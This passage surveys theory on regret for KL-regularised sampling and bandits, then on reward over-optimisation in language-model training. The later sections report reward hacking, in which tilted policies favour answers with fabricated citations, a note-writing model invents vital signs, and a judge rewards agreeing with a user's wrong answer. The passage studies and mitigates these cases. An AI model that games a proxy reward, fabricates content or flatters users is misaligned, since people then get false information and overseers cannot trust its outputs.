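With many parameters, the learner usually has to approximate the posterior, and it uses the approximation in every round. Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, asks whether the errors add up. Let ε_t be the typical distance of the exact posterior from the best parameter after t rounds, and α_t the typical distance between the approximate and exact posteriors. Both are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Under smoothness conditions on the loss, the approximation adds at most a constant times

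Σ_t (ε_t α_t + α_t²)

to the expected regret.

An approximation error therefore matters less as the exact posterior narrows. If ε_t and α_t both equal 1/√t, the sum over 10,000 rounds is about 20 and grows as log T. If each round's term were proportional to α_t alone, the sum would be about 200 and grow as √T. Ohn proves that exact Gibbs posteriors have regret of order log T for a class of linear models with strongly convex losses, and that a sampler based on noisy gradient descent preserves this rate. However, the sampler computes its gradients from all the data so far, so each round takes more computation than the last.

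Approximation can also save memory. In one model, the learner estimates a separate parameter for each of infinitely many categories. Ohn updates only the most common categories and leaves the rest at their prior. If the jth category's frequency is proportional to 1/j² and the parameters satisfy a particular smoothness condition, the number of categories to store falls from order T^(1/2) to order T^(1/5). Ignoring constants, this is a drop from 1,000 to 16 after a million rounds. Regret still grows at the best possible rate. Unlike the bound for exact exponential weights, these results assume that the data share a fixed best parameter, so they do not cover data chosen by an adversary.

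### Sampling regret

A learner that tries outputs gets feedback only on the ones it tries. For example, a news site that shows a reader one headline does not see how the reader would have responded to the others. Problems in which the learner sees only the noisy reward of the option it picked are called bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The usual aim is to find the best option and keep choosing it.

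Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, study a learner that instead aims to sample from the Gibbs distribution q* of the unknown reward function r. In each round it chooses a working reward function g_t, draws an option from q_t(a) = π₀(a) exp(ηg_t(a))/Z and observes that option's reward plus noise. Its sampling regret after T rounds is

(1/η) Σ_t KL(q_t ‖ q*).

Each term equals the gap between the best KL-penalised reward and the one q_t achieves, by the identity that proved the Gibbs posterior optimal. Dividing by η expresses the divergence in units of reward. As η grows without limit, sampling regret approaches ordinary bandit regret.

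At a small η, a learner can have low sampling regret and high ordinary regret. If two headlines have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and equal reference probabilities, the target at η = 1 gives the worse one a probability of 47.5%. A learner that matched this target for 10,000 rounds would have no sampling regret, but its total reward would average 475 less than that of a learner that always showed the better headline.

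### Why small errors cost so little

Suppose two headlines are equally good and have equal reference probabilities, but the learner overestimates one of them by 0.1. At η = 1 it shows that headline 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, and its penalised reward falls short by 0.00125. Halving the error to 0.05 cuts the shortfall to a quarter. The penalised objective is smooth and q* is its maximum, so a small move away from q* lowers it only to second order. This does not hold for a learner that always picks the option with the highest estimate. If one headline is better by 0.09, an error of 0.1 can make that learner choose the other and lose the full 0.09.

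After n tries, the average observed reward of an option is typically off by about 1/√n. Over T rounds, these errors sum to order √T, while their squares sum to order log T. The slower growth of the squared errors is the main reason regret can grow only logarithmically at a fixed η.

Earlier regret proofs did not fully exploit the KL penalty in the objective. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that these proofs used the fact that the learner's policy maximises its own estimated objective, but discarded how much better it scored on that objective than the true optimal policy. The remaining sum of errors gave a regret bound of order √T. Zhao, Ye and colleagues kept the discarded terms and obtained the first logarithmic regret bound for learners that face a new context, such as a prompt, in each round.

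### Two ways to explore

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh analyse two algorithms. The first, upper confidence sampling, repeats four steps:

1. Use the data so far to find the reward functions that remain plausible.
2. For each option, take the highest reward that any plausible function gives it.
3. Form the Gibbs distribution for these optimistic rewards.
4. Draw an option from it and observe the reward.

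Suppose headline A has an average reward of 0.6 after many tries, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.65, and headline B has an average of 0.5 after a few tries, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.8. With η = 5 and equal reference probabilities, a learner that uses the averages picks B 38% of the time. The optimistic learner uses the upper limits, 0.65 and 0.8, and picks B 68% of the time. If B turns out to be poor, the new data soon lower its upper limit.

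The second algorithm, called Thompson sampling for sampling, starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it by Bayes' theorem. In each round it draws one reward function from this belief posterior, forms the Gibbs distribution for that function and draws an option from that distribution. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, also draws a reward function but then picks the option with the highest reward under it. The new algorithm is its counterpart for a learner that aims to sample.

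The guarantee for the optimistic algorithm has a short proof. Let d(a) be the amount by which the optimistic reward of a exceeds its true reward. Then

KL(q_t ‖ q*) = η E[d] + log E[exp(−ηd)],

with both averages taken under q_t. If the true reward function is among the plausible ones, d is never negative, so the logarithm is at most zero and the regret in that round is at most E[d]. For x ≥ 0 we also have exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. Combining this with log u ≤ u − 1 shows that the regret is at most (η/2) E[d²]. Since d(a) cannot exceed the width of the plausible range for a, both bounds shrink as the learner collects data.

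In the posterior-sampling algorithm, the drawn reward function may be too low as well as too high, but given the data, it has the same distribution as the true one, so the logs of their normalisers cancel on average. This gives similar bounds, with η in place of η/2. These bounds hold on average over reward functions drawn from the prior, so they depend on the prior being right. For both algorithms, the same bounds apply to KL(q* ‖ q_t), which is large when the learner gives too little probability to outputs that are likely under the target.

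### How the advantage fades as η grows

Adding up the two bounds over T rounds gives, up to constants and for a simple set of reward functions,

sampling regret ≤ min(√(T log T), η log T).

The first expression is the usual bandit rate and does not depend on η. The second is smaller when η is below √(T/log T).

| η | Bound after 10,000 rounds | Bound after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 14 |
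| 10 | 92 | 138 |
| 100 | 303 | 1,382 |
| 1,000 | 303 | 3,717 |

At η = 1, the logarithmic bound is 33 times smaller than the usual rate after 10,000 rounds. At η = 100, it becomes smaller than the usual rate only after about 117,000 rounds. At η = 1,000, which corresponds to the common language-model setting of β = 0.001, this takes more than 16 million rounds.

Richer sets of reward functions delay the advantage further. The bound is roughly min(√(DT), ηD), where D measures the complexity of the set. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, D is of order d², so a reward model with 512 adjustable weights in its last layer would have a D of about 260,000. Even after a million rounds, ηD would be the smaller term only for η below about 2, ignoring constants and logarithms.

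An upper bound alone cannot show that the advantage fades, since a better proof might improve it. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh leave open whether there is a matching lower bound for general reward functions. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had already settled most of the question for K separate options. When η is at most √(T/K), a version of the optimistic algorithm has regret of at most about ηK log² T, and every algorithm has regret of at least order ηK log(T/(η²K)) on some problem. When η is larger, both bounds are of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

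A rough calculation explains the factor ηK. After t rounds, the learner has tried each option about t/K times, so the squared errors of its reward estimates are about K/t. The regret per round is η times this, which adds up to about ηK log T over T rounds. To turn this into a lower bound, Ji and colleagues constructed problems in which half the options are slightly better or worse than the rest, so the learner must estimate many rewards at once.

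They also simulated four options for a million rounds, for which the threshold √(T/K) is 500. They tried η = 5, 20, 100 and 500, as well as the ordinary bandit problem, where η is infinite. In the ordinary problem, worst-case regret grew as √t after the first 100 rounds. At every finite η, its growth slowed over time, more so at smaller values.

### When no deliberate exploration is needed

Optimism makes the learner try options it knows little about. A greedy learner instead uses its current best estimate of the reward function, but it still explores somewhat because it samples from a Gibbs distribution. If the estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, each option's probability stays within a factor of e^η of its reference probability, so at η = 1 each option keeps at least about 37% of that probability.

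Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration*, prove that this is nearly enough for a finite set of options at η = 1. Their learner tries each option a number of times proportional to log T, where T is the number of rounds, and then samples greedily. Its total KL divergence from the target is within logarithmic factors of the lowest possible. Trying each option only once at the start worsens the guarantee by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of T. Even a learner that deliberately underestimates uncertain options has a similar guarantee. The initial tries take up a small share of the rounds only when T is very large. With a noise level of 1 and 10,000 rounds, the theorem requires 332 tries of each option, so ten options would use a third of the rounds.

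*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to comparisons. In each round, the learner draws one answer from its current policy and another from the reference model, and a judge picks the better one. The learner then finds the reward function that best fits all the choices so far under the Bradley–Terry model and uses that function's Gibbs distribution as its next policy. Regret again grows as log T. A similar result holds for preferences that no reward function fits, such as the cycle among three judges described earlier. The target is then the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred answer.

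These greedy guarantees include an extra factor of e^η, which is 2.7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 10. At large η, a greedy learner can get stuck on a worse option. With headlines A and B from the earlier example and η = 100, it would pick B about once in 22,000 rounds, even though B might be much better. Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimism in simulations with six options and η = 1, where greedy sampling should do well. Regret grew very similarly for both methods and was slightly higher for the greedy learner.

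Greedy sampling needs less computation because the learner only has to fit one reward function. The alternative, finding the highest plausible reward of every option, is a hard optimisation problem for a general class of reward functions.

### Coverage by the reference model

A learner that relies on data from the reference model also depends on what that model produces. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) studies a two-stage sampling method with N candidate reward functions. To get within ε of the best penalised reward, it needs a number of samples of order

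max(η²c², η/ε) × log N.

The coverage coefficient c is large when the reference model rarely produces the outputs that would distinguish the candidates. Suppose η = 10 and ε = 0.01, so that η/ε is 1,000. With c = 2 the other term is 400 and coverage does not matter, but with c = 10 it is 10,000 and determines how many samples are needed. The coverage term does not depend on ε, so it stays the same as ε shrinks. The paper also proves that at least η log N/ε samples are necessary, up to a constant, when ε is small. Zhao and colleagues removed the coverage condition by using optimism, which leads the learner to seek out the informative outputs itself.

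A learner that cannot collect new data has no such remedy. Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling succeeds with a fixed set of at least 6ηe^(2η+1) × C × log(N/δ)/ε comparisons, where C measures how well the data cover pairs of answers from the reference model. With perfect coverage (C = 1), N = 1,000 candidate reward functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 12,000 comparisons at η = 1 and 178 million at η = 5, though far fewer may be enough.

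### The assumptions behind logarithmic regret

All these results assume bounded rewards, and the guarantees depend on the range. If rewards run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the extra factor in a greedy learner's guarantee at η = 1 is e¹⁰ instead of e.

The guarantees for general reward functions also require the true function to be in the class the learner considers. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for the optimistic algorithm includes a term of 2T times the probability that the true function is ever outside the plausible set. With a correct class, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh can keep that probability below 1/T, so the term is at most 2. Suppose readers like medium-length answers best, but every function in the class rises or falls steadily with length. Then the true function is never in the plausible set, so the term is 2T and the bound guarantees nothing.

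For tasks with several steps, Zhao and colleagues also assume that planning one step back from any value function in the class gives another function in the class. Their bound is then multiplied by the square of the number of steps.

Finally, the learner must be able to sample exactly from the Gibbs distribution of its working reward function. This is easy with a short list of headlines, but for a language model's answers it is as hard as the sampling problem in the previous section. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh leave open what happens when sampling is only approximate. Ohn's theorem does not answer this question because it covers prediction, where the learner can compute every hypothesis's loss after each round. When a bandit learner samples badly, it also collects different data, which affects its later estimates.

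## What happens when the reward is wrong

A Gibbs distribution is optimal for the reward used to compute it. In practice that reward, such as a reward model's score, is a proxy for the quality people care about, called the true reward. Suppose a language model's reference distribution gives an ordinary answer 90% of the probability, a good answer 9.9%, and an answer with fabricated citations 0.1%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The proxy gives credit for citations, even fabricated ones, and its scores for the three answers are 0, 1 and 2.

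| η | Ordinary, good, fabricated | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900, 0.099, 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.534, 0.434, 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.273, 0.604, 0.123 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.097, 0.582, 0.321 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.000, 0.032, 0.968 | 1.97 | −0.94 |

As η increases, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks near η = 2.8 and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

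As η increases, the average true reward changes at the rate Cov_q(true reward, proxy reward), where q is the current distribution. This average rises as long as higher proxy scores go with better answers under q. Checking the reference model's answers can miss a later fall in true reward, since the two rewards have a correlation of 0.95 there. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the proxy as a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious component, and gives a similar example in which fine-tuning lowers the true acceptance rate although the reward looked predictive in training.

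### What a KL budget still guarantees

A limit on KL divergence restricts how much the true reward can change, whatever the proxy is. Suppose the reference model chooses answers without regard to their true reward r, which is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let q be any policy with KL(q ‖ π₀) ≤ K. The Donsker–Varadhan formula, with t(r − μ) as the score for some t > 0, gives

t(E_q[r] − μ) ≤ K + log E_π₀[exp(t(r − μ))] = K + t²σ²/2,

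E_q[r] − μ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

E_q[r] − μ ≤ σ√(2K), by choosing t = √(2K)/σ.

With K = 2, the average true reward can rise by at most 2σ, and with K = 8 by at most 4σ, so doubling the maximum gain requires quadrupling K. The average true reward can also fall by at most σ√(2K), by the same argument applied to −r.

The policy reaches the upper limit when the proxy equals the true reward. If the two are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, tilting by the proxy raises the true reward by ρσ√(2K). A noisy proxy therefore yields a smaller gain for the same K, but more optimisation never lowers the true reward as long as ρ is positive.

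### The rise-then-fall curve

Real reward models behave worse than this Gaussian model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a six-billion-parameter reward model playing the part of the true reward, because human labels would have cost too much. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its comparisons and optimised a language model against each proxy. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they found that the true reward followed

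- d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted for each method and proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies gave higher peaks.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the true reward, so its effect was like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning led to a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

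Methods without a separate reward model show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. A correction for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL, but it did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

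### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, derives one from a simple model. Each possible answer has an independent Gaussian true reward, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers. The data say nothing about the others, whose expected reward stays at the average, so a policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared. This gives a second limit:

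gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With M comparisons, the gain is therefore at most about σ√(2 log M), no matter how large the KL budget is. For p = 1, the limit is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a policy for which the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and M are large.

They advise letting the divergence budget K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget forgoes some improvement, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Doubling the data therefore raises the budget by only about 0.7 nats. Best-of-n has a divergence of about log n − 1, so n can grow in proportion to M.

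To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true reward across all n. With noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, compared with roughly 70% to 80% for a line in √M. Exponential tilting gave nearly the same results as best-of-n.

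The evidence for the square root is weaker than that for logarithmic growth. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, although √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. With Bradley–Terry noise in the labels, the fit fell to about 95% or 96%. Each line had two free constants, so the test checks the shape of the growth but not the predicted height.

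### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Suppose the proxy is the true reward r plus an error e that is independent of r under the reference. The Gibbs weight then splits into two factors:

exp(η(r + e)) = exp(ηr) exp(ηe).

Tilting by the proxy therefore has the same effect on the true reward as tilting by the true reward. The error increases the KL divergence, but at a given η it does not reduce the average true reward. This argument works only if Z is finite, which depends on the tails of the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that with independent, light-tailed error and an unbounded true reward, weakening the KL penalty can raise the average true reward without limit.

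With heavy-tailed error, proxy reward can grow without limit even when the KL divergence is tiny. In the earlier example, proxy reward rises from 2 to about 22 at a divergence of 0.00015. The budget bound limits the gain in a Gaussian true reward to 0.017σ at that divergence, so nearly all of the rise is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

Training might not find such a policy. Bounding the reward prevents it from growing without limit but can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that, with its profits clipped, would have no incentive to consider the size of very large gains or losses.

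The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were approximately Gaussian, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings also found no way to raise the average reward much with only a small divergence. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but do not prove it, because the researchers measured rewards rather than errors.

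If the errors are light-tailed, they must depend on the true reward for it to fall as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy equals the true reward, except that it adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1. The error is light-tailed and has zero mean at every level of true reward. Tilting by this proxy at η = 2 gives an average true reward of 0.49, while an exact proxy would give 2, because most of the highest scores belong to mediocre answers that happened to get a large positive error.

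Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps the scores in order. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards with a KL penalty, its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

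They propose replacing KL with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

(1/(α − 1)) log E_q[(q/π₀)^(α−1)],

which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. For α = 2 and a fixed divergence budget, the optimal policy has the same form as under the chi-squared penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that any fixed budget then keeps the average proxy reward finite for a class of heavy tails. The class excludes power laws, such as a chance of 1/t² of exceeding t, and the theorem limits the inflation of the proxy without promising any true gain.

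In the experiments, higher orders of the Rényi divergence gave smoother curves and closer agreement between the two reward models. Part of that improvement may come from a stronger penalty, because the penalty's weight stayed at 1 and the divergence never falls as its order rises.

### When a policy leaves the reward model's training data

A reward model learns from answers written by earlier models, and optimisation then moves the policy towards different answers. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate the effect of this shift from ordinary sampling error. They consider a policy tested on N prompts with m answers each, with rewards between 0 and 1. As many training programs do, they clip each log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to lie between −c and c. For a policy fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured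 objective differs from the true KL-penalised objective by at most the sum of

- a sampling error, (1 + 2βc) × [√(log(4/δ)/(2N)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2Nm))]
- a reward-shift error, C × (the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution)
- a clipping error, β times the average amount by which the log-ratios exceed the clipping limit.

The coverage factor C is √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's answer distribution from the reward model's training distribution. C equals 1 when the two distributions match.

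Suppose 10,000 prompts have four answers each, with β = 0.05, c = 10 and δ = 0.05. The sampling error is then at most 0.044. If the policy is best-of-16 and the reward model was trained on the reference model's answers, C is 2.9, so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 gives a reward-shift error of up to 0.29. Using ten times as many prompts lowers the bound on the sampling error to 0.014 but doesn't change the bound on the reward-shift error.

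C is at least e^(K/2), where K is the policy's KL divergence from the training distribution, so it grows quickly as the policy moves away. This lower bound is about 2.7 when K = 2 and about 55 when K = 8. With the same reward model, the guarantee is useless at K = 8, although the actual error could be much smaller. Tang and colleagues suggest collecting preference data closer to the answers the policy now gives, which lowers C. They also acknowledge that the reward model's error relative to the true reward usually can't be observed from comparisons.

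### Why averaging over rewards adds no caution

A posterior over reward functions might seem to protect against errors, because it records which rewards the data leave uncertain. Averaging the KL-penalised objective over the posterior does not use that information. Let w(r) be the posterior probability of reward function r, and let r̄ be the posterior mean reward. The objective is linear in the reward, so

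Σ_r w(r) {E_q[r] − β KL(q ‖ π₀)} = E_q[r̄] − β KL(q ‖ π₀).

The best policy is the Gibbs distribution for the mean reward r̄, so two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same policy. Suppose answers A and B are equally probable under the reference. A has a reward of 0.5, and B has a reward of 0 or 1.2 with equal probability. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy picks B 73% of the time. It would do the same if B's reward were −10 or 11.2 with equal probability, because the mean would still be 0.6.

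Conditioning on an invented "optimality" event would make the problem worse, because it averages the exponential weights instead of the rewards. As in the earlier gamble example, the good outcome dominates the average, and the probability of B rises from 73% to 99.8%.

The posterior mean provides one kind of protection because it moves the estimates for little-tested answers towards the prior. Aouad and colleagues show that, in their model, a policy's expected true reward equals its expected posterior mean reward, even if someone used the data to choose the policy. If the prior and the noise model are right, a larger KL budget therefore cannot lower the expected true reward of the optimal policy. Over-optimisation can happen on average only if the proxy differs from the correct posterior mean, which is possible when the proxy is a network fitted to limited comparisons.

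### Pessimistic and ensemble rewards

To make the policy cautious, the objective must penalise uncertainty. A pessimistic reward does this by subtracting a multiple of the posterior standard deviation from the mean. B's standard deviation is 0.6, so subtracting half of it lowers B's reward from 0.6 to 0.3, and at β = 0.1 the policy then picks A 88% of the time. A version that needs less computation uses an ensemble of reward models, and the policy maximises either the lowest score or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Each model may add its own constant to the scores for a prompt, so the scores need a common baseline before they are combined.

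Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the maximum-likelihood reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant answers well enough. They also cite experiments in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues, who ran some of those experiments, state in their paper's title that ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking.

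Shared errors explain part of the problem. If every model in an ensemble overrates long answers by the same amount, the models agree and the penalty for disagreement is zero. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) calculate that m equally good models with Gaussian scores are worth m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones if each pair has a correlation of ρ. At ρ = 0.5, an ensemble of any size is worth no more than two independent models.

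### Tuning the tilt at sampling time

With a small set of true-reward scores, one can look directly for the point where average true reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) does this for best-of-n and related sampling methods. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, takes answers with both proxy and true scores, replaces the proxy scores with their ranks, and finds the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. That setting is n for best-of-n and the inverse temperature for soft best-of-n, which picks among the samples with exponential weights. In soft best-of-n, the average true reward stops rising when the covariance between true reward and proxy rank reaches zero.

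Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, but this is too broad. Suppose the true reward is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, where u is the share of reference answers with a lower proxy score. The average true reward of best-of-n is then 0.55 at n = 4, 0.45 at n = 30 and 0.58 at n = 100. The average changes direction at most once if the true reward itself does so at most once as the proxy rank rises. Otherwise, a search may stop at a minor peak.

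In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the researchers made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of scores. Tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small proxies on up to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and tested them on 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak in true reward when over-optimisation occurred. When optimising the proxy by any amount did harm, the best setting was the reference model.

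Tuning needs true rewards for a sample of answers, but only once. It also adjusts a single number, η. In the example at the start of this section, the best η gives an average true reward of 0.49, because any larger value makes the fabricated answer too likely.

### Tempering the reference model

Wang and colleagues add a second parameter, s, and raise the reference probabilities to that power, so the target is proportional to π_ref(y)^s exp(ηr(y)). A value of s above one favours answers that have high probability under the reference model. In the opening example, s = 1.5 and η = 4 give the good answer a probability of 64% and the fabricated one 4%, for an average true reward of 0.61. No value of η alone achieves this. Raising s above one works here because the overrated answer is also the rarest. It would be harmful if the best answers were rare.

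The method also extends to several models. It adds their scores using weights, which can be negative, and chooses the weights that maximise the true reward on a calibration set. Wang and colleagues first tested it on multiple-choice science questions, with 200 for calibration and 4,041 for testing. The reference model was right 63% of the time, and they simulated proxies of varying accuracy. The calibrated combination generally did better than either the reference model or the proxy alone. When the proxy was worse than guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, which made the answers it scored highly less likely.

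They then combined four small language models on school mathematics problems. One model wrote up to 200 answers, and the weighted scores of all four determined which answer was returned. The table gives accuracy averaged over different numbers of answers.

| Model writing the answers | Single answer | Strongest best-of-n rival | Highest calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
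| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing among many answers, and calibration improves on the strongest rival by at most about three percentage points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models were small and the tasks narrow. A program can check the answers in both tasks, which makes true rewards easy to obtain.

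### Labelling the answers that training would favour

Tuning and tempering do not correct the proxy's errors. Another approach is to use expert labels to correct the proxy before training, but the result depends on which answers the experts label. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) consider an automated judge that is accurate on typical answers but overrates a few rare ones. Labelling a sample of the base model's own answers seldom uncovers the error, because the sample rarely includes the overrated answers.

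Let h be the true reward, r the corrected judge's reward and ρ the distribution of the answers that experts label. The regret from training on r is at most

(η/2) × C_ρ × Var_ρ(h − r).

The coverage factor C_ρ is the largest ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability under ρ, over all answers and all training rewards on the line between r and h. It is large if training could favour an answer that experts are unlikely to see.

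The method, called envelope sampling, considers every reward function within a chosen distance of the current judge. For each answer, it takes the highest probability that training on any of those rewards would give, then rescales these values to add to one. The resulting distribution has the smallest worst-case coverage factor. It can be computed from the probabilities of a model trained on the current judge, and it gives extra weight to answers to which that model gives low probability. It can be sampled by drawing answers from that model and rejecting some of them.

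Sampling from the envelope instead of the base model can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In a simplified setting, m equally likely bad answers have total probability ε under the base model, and each label corrects one answer. Finding them all takes on the order of (m/ε) log m labels on samples from the base model, but only m log m on samples from the envelope. With m = 100 and ε = 0.01, those figures are about 46,000 and 460, ignoring constants.

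Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on a four-billion-parameter model that writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete documentation, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs. Another language model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the researchers then trained the note-writing model on the revised judge's preferences.

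| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, with labels on the base model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, with labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The two trained models differed in quality by 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). Envelope sampling mainly prevented harm, since the quality of the model trained with it was hardly higher than before training.

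A second experiment used trivia questions with two possible answers, the correct one and a wrong one that the user believed. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. Tilting the model by the judge's score at η = 4 raised its error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Labelling 256 envelope samples reduced the error rate to 2.1%, while labelling 256 of the base model's answers left it above 33%. Labelling all 116 question-and-answer pairs took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base model.

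The theory assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within the chosen distance of the original judge, which is usually impossible to verify. It also treats training as an exact exponential tilt. In the clinical experiment, another language model rated the notes and flagged invented findings in place of physicians, so any errors it made would have affected both the labels and the reported results.
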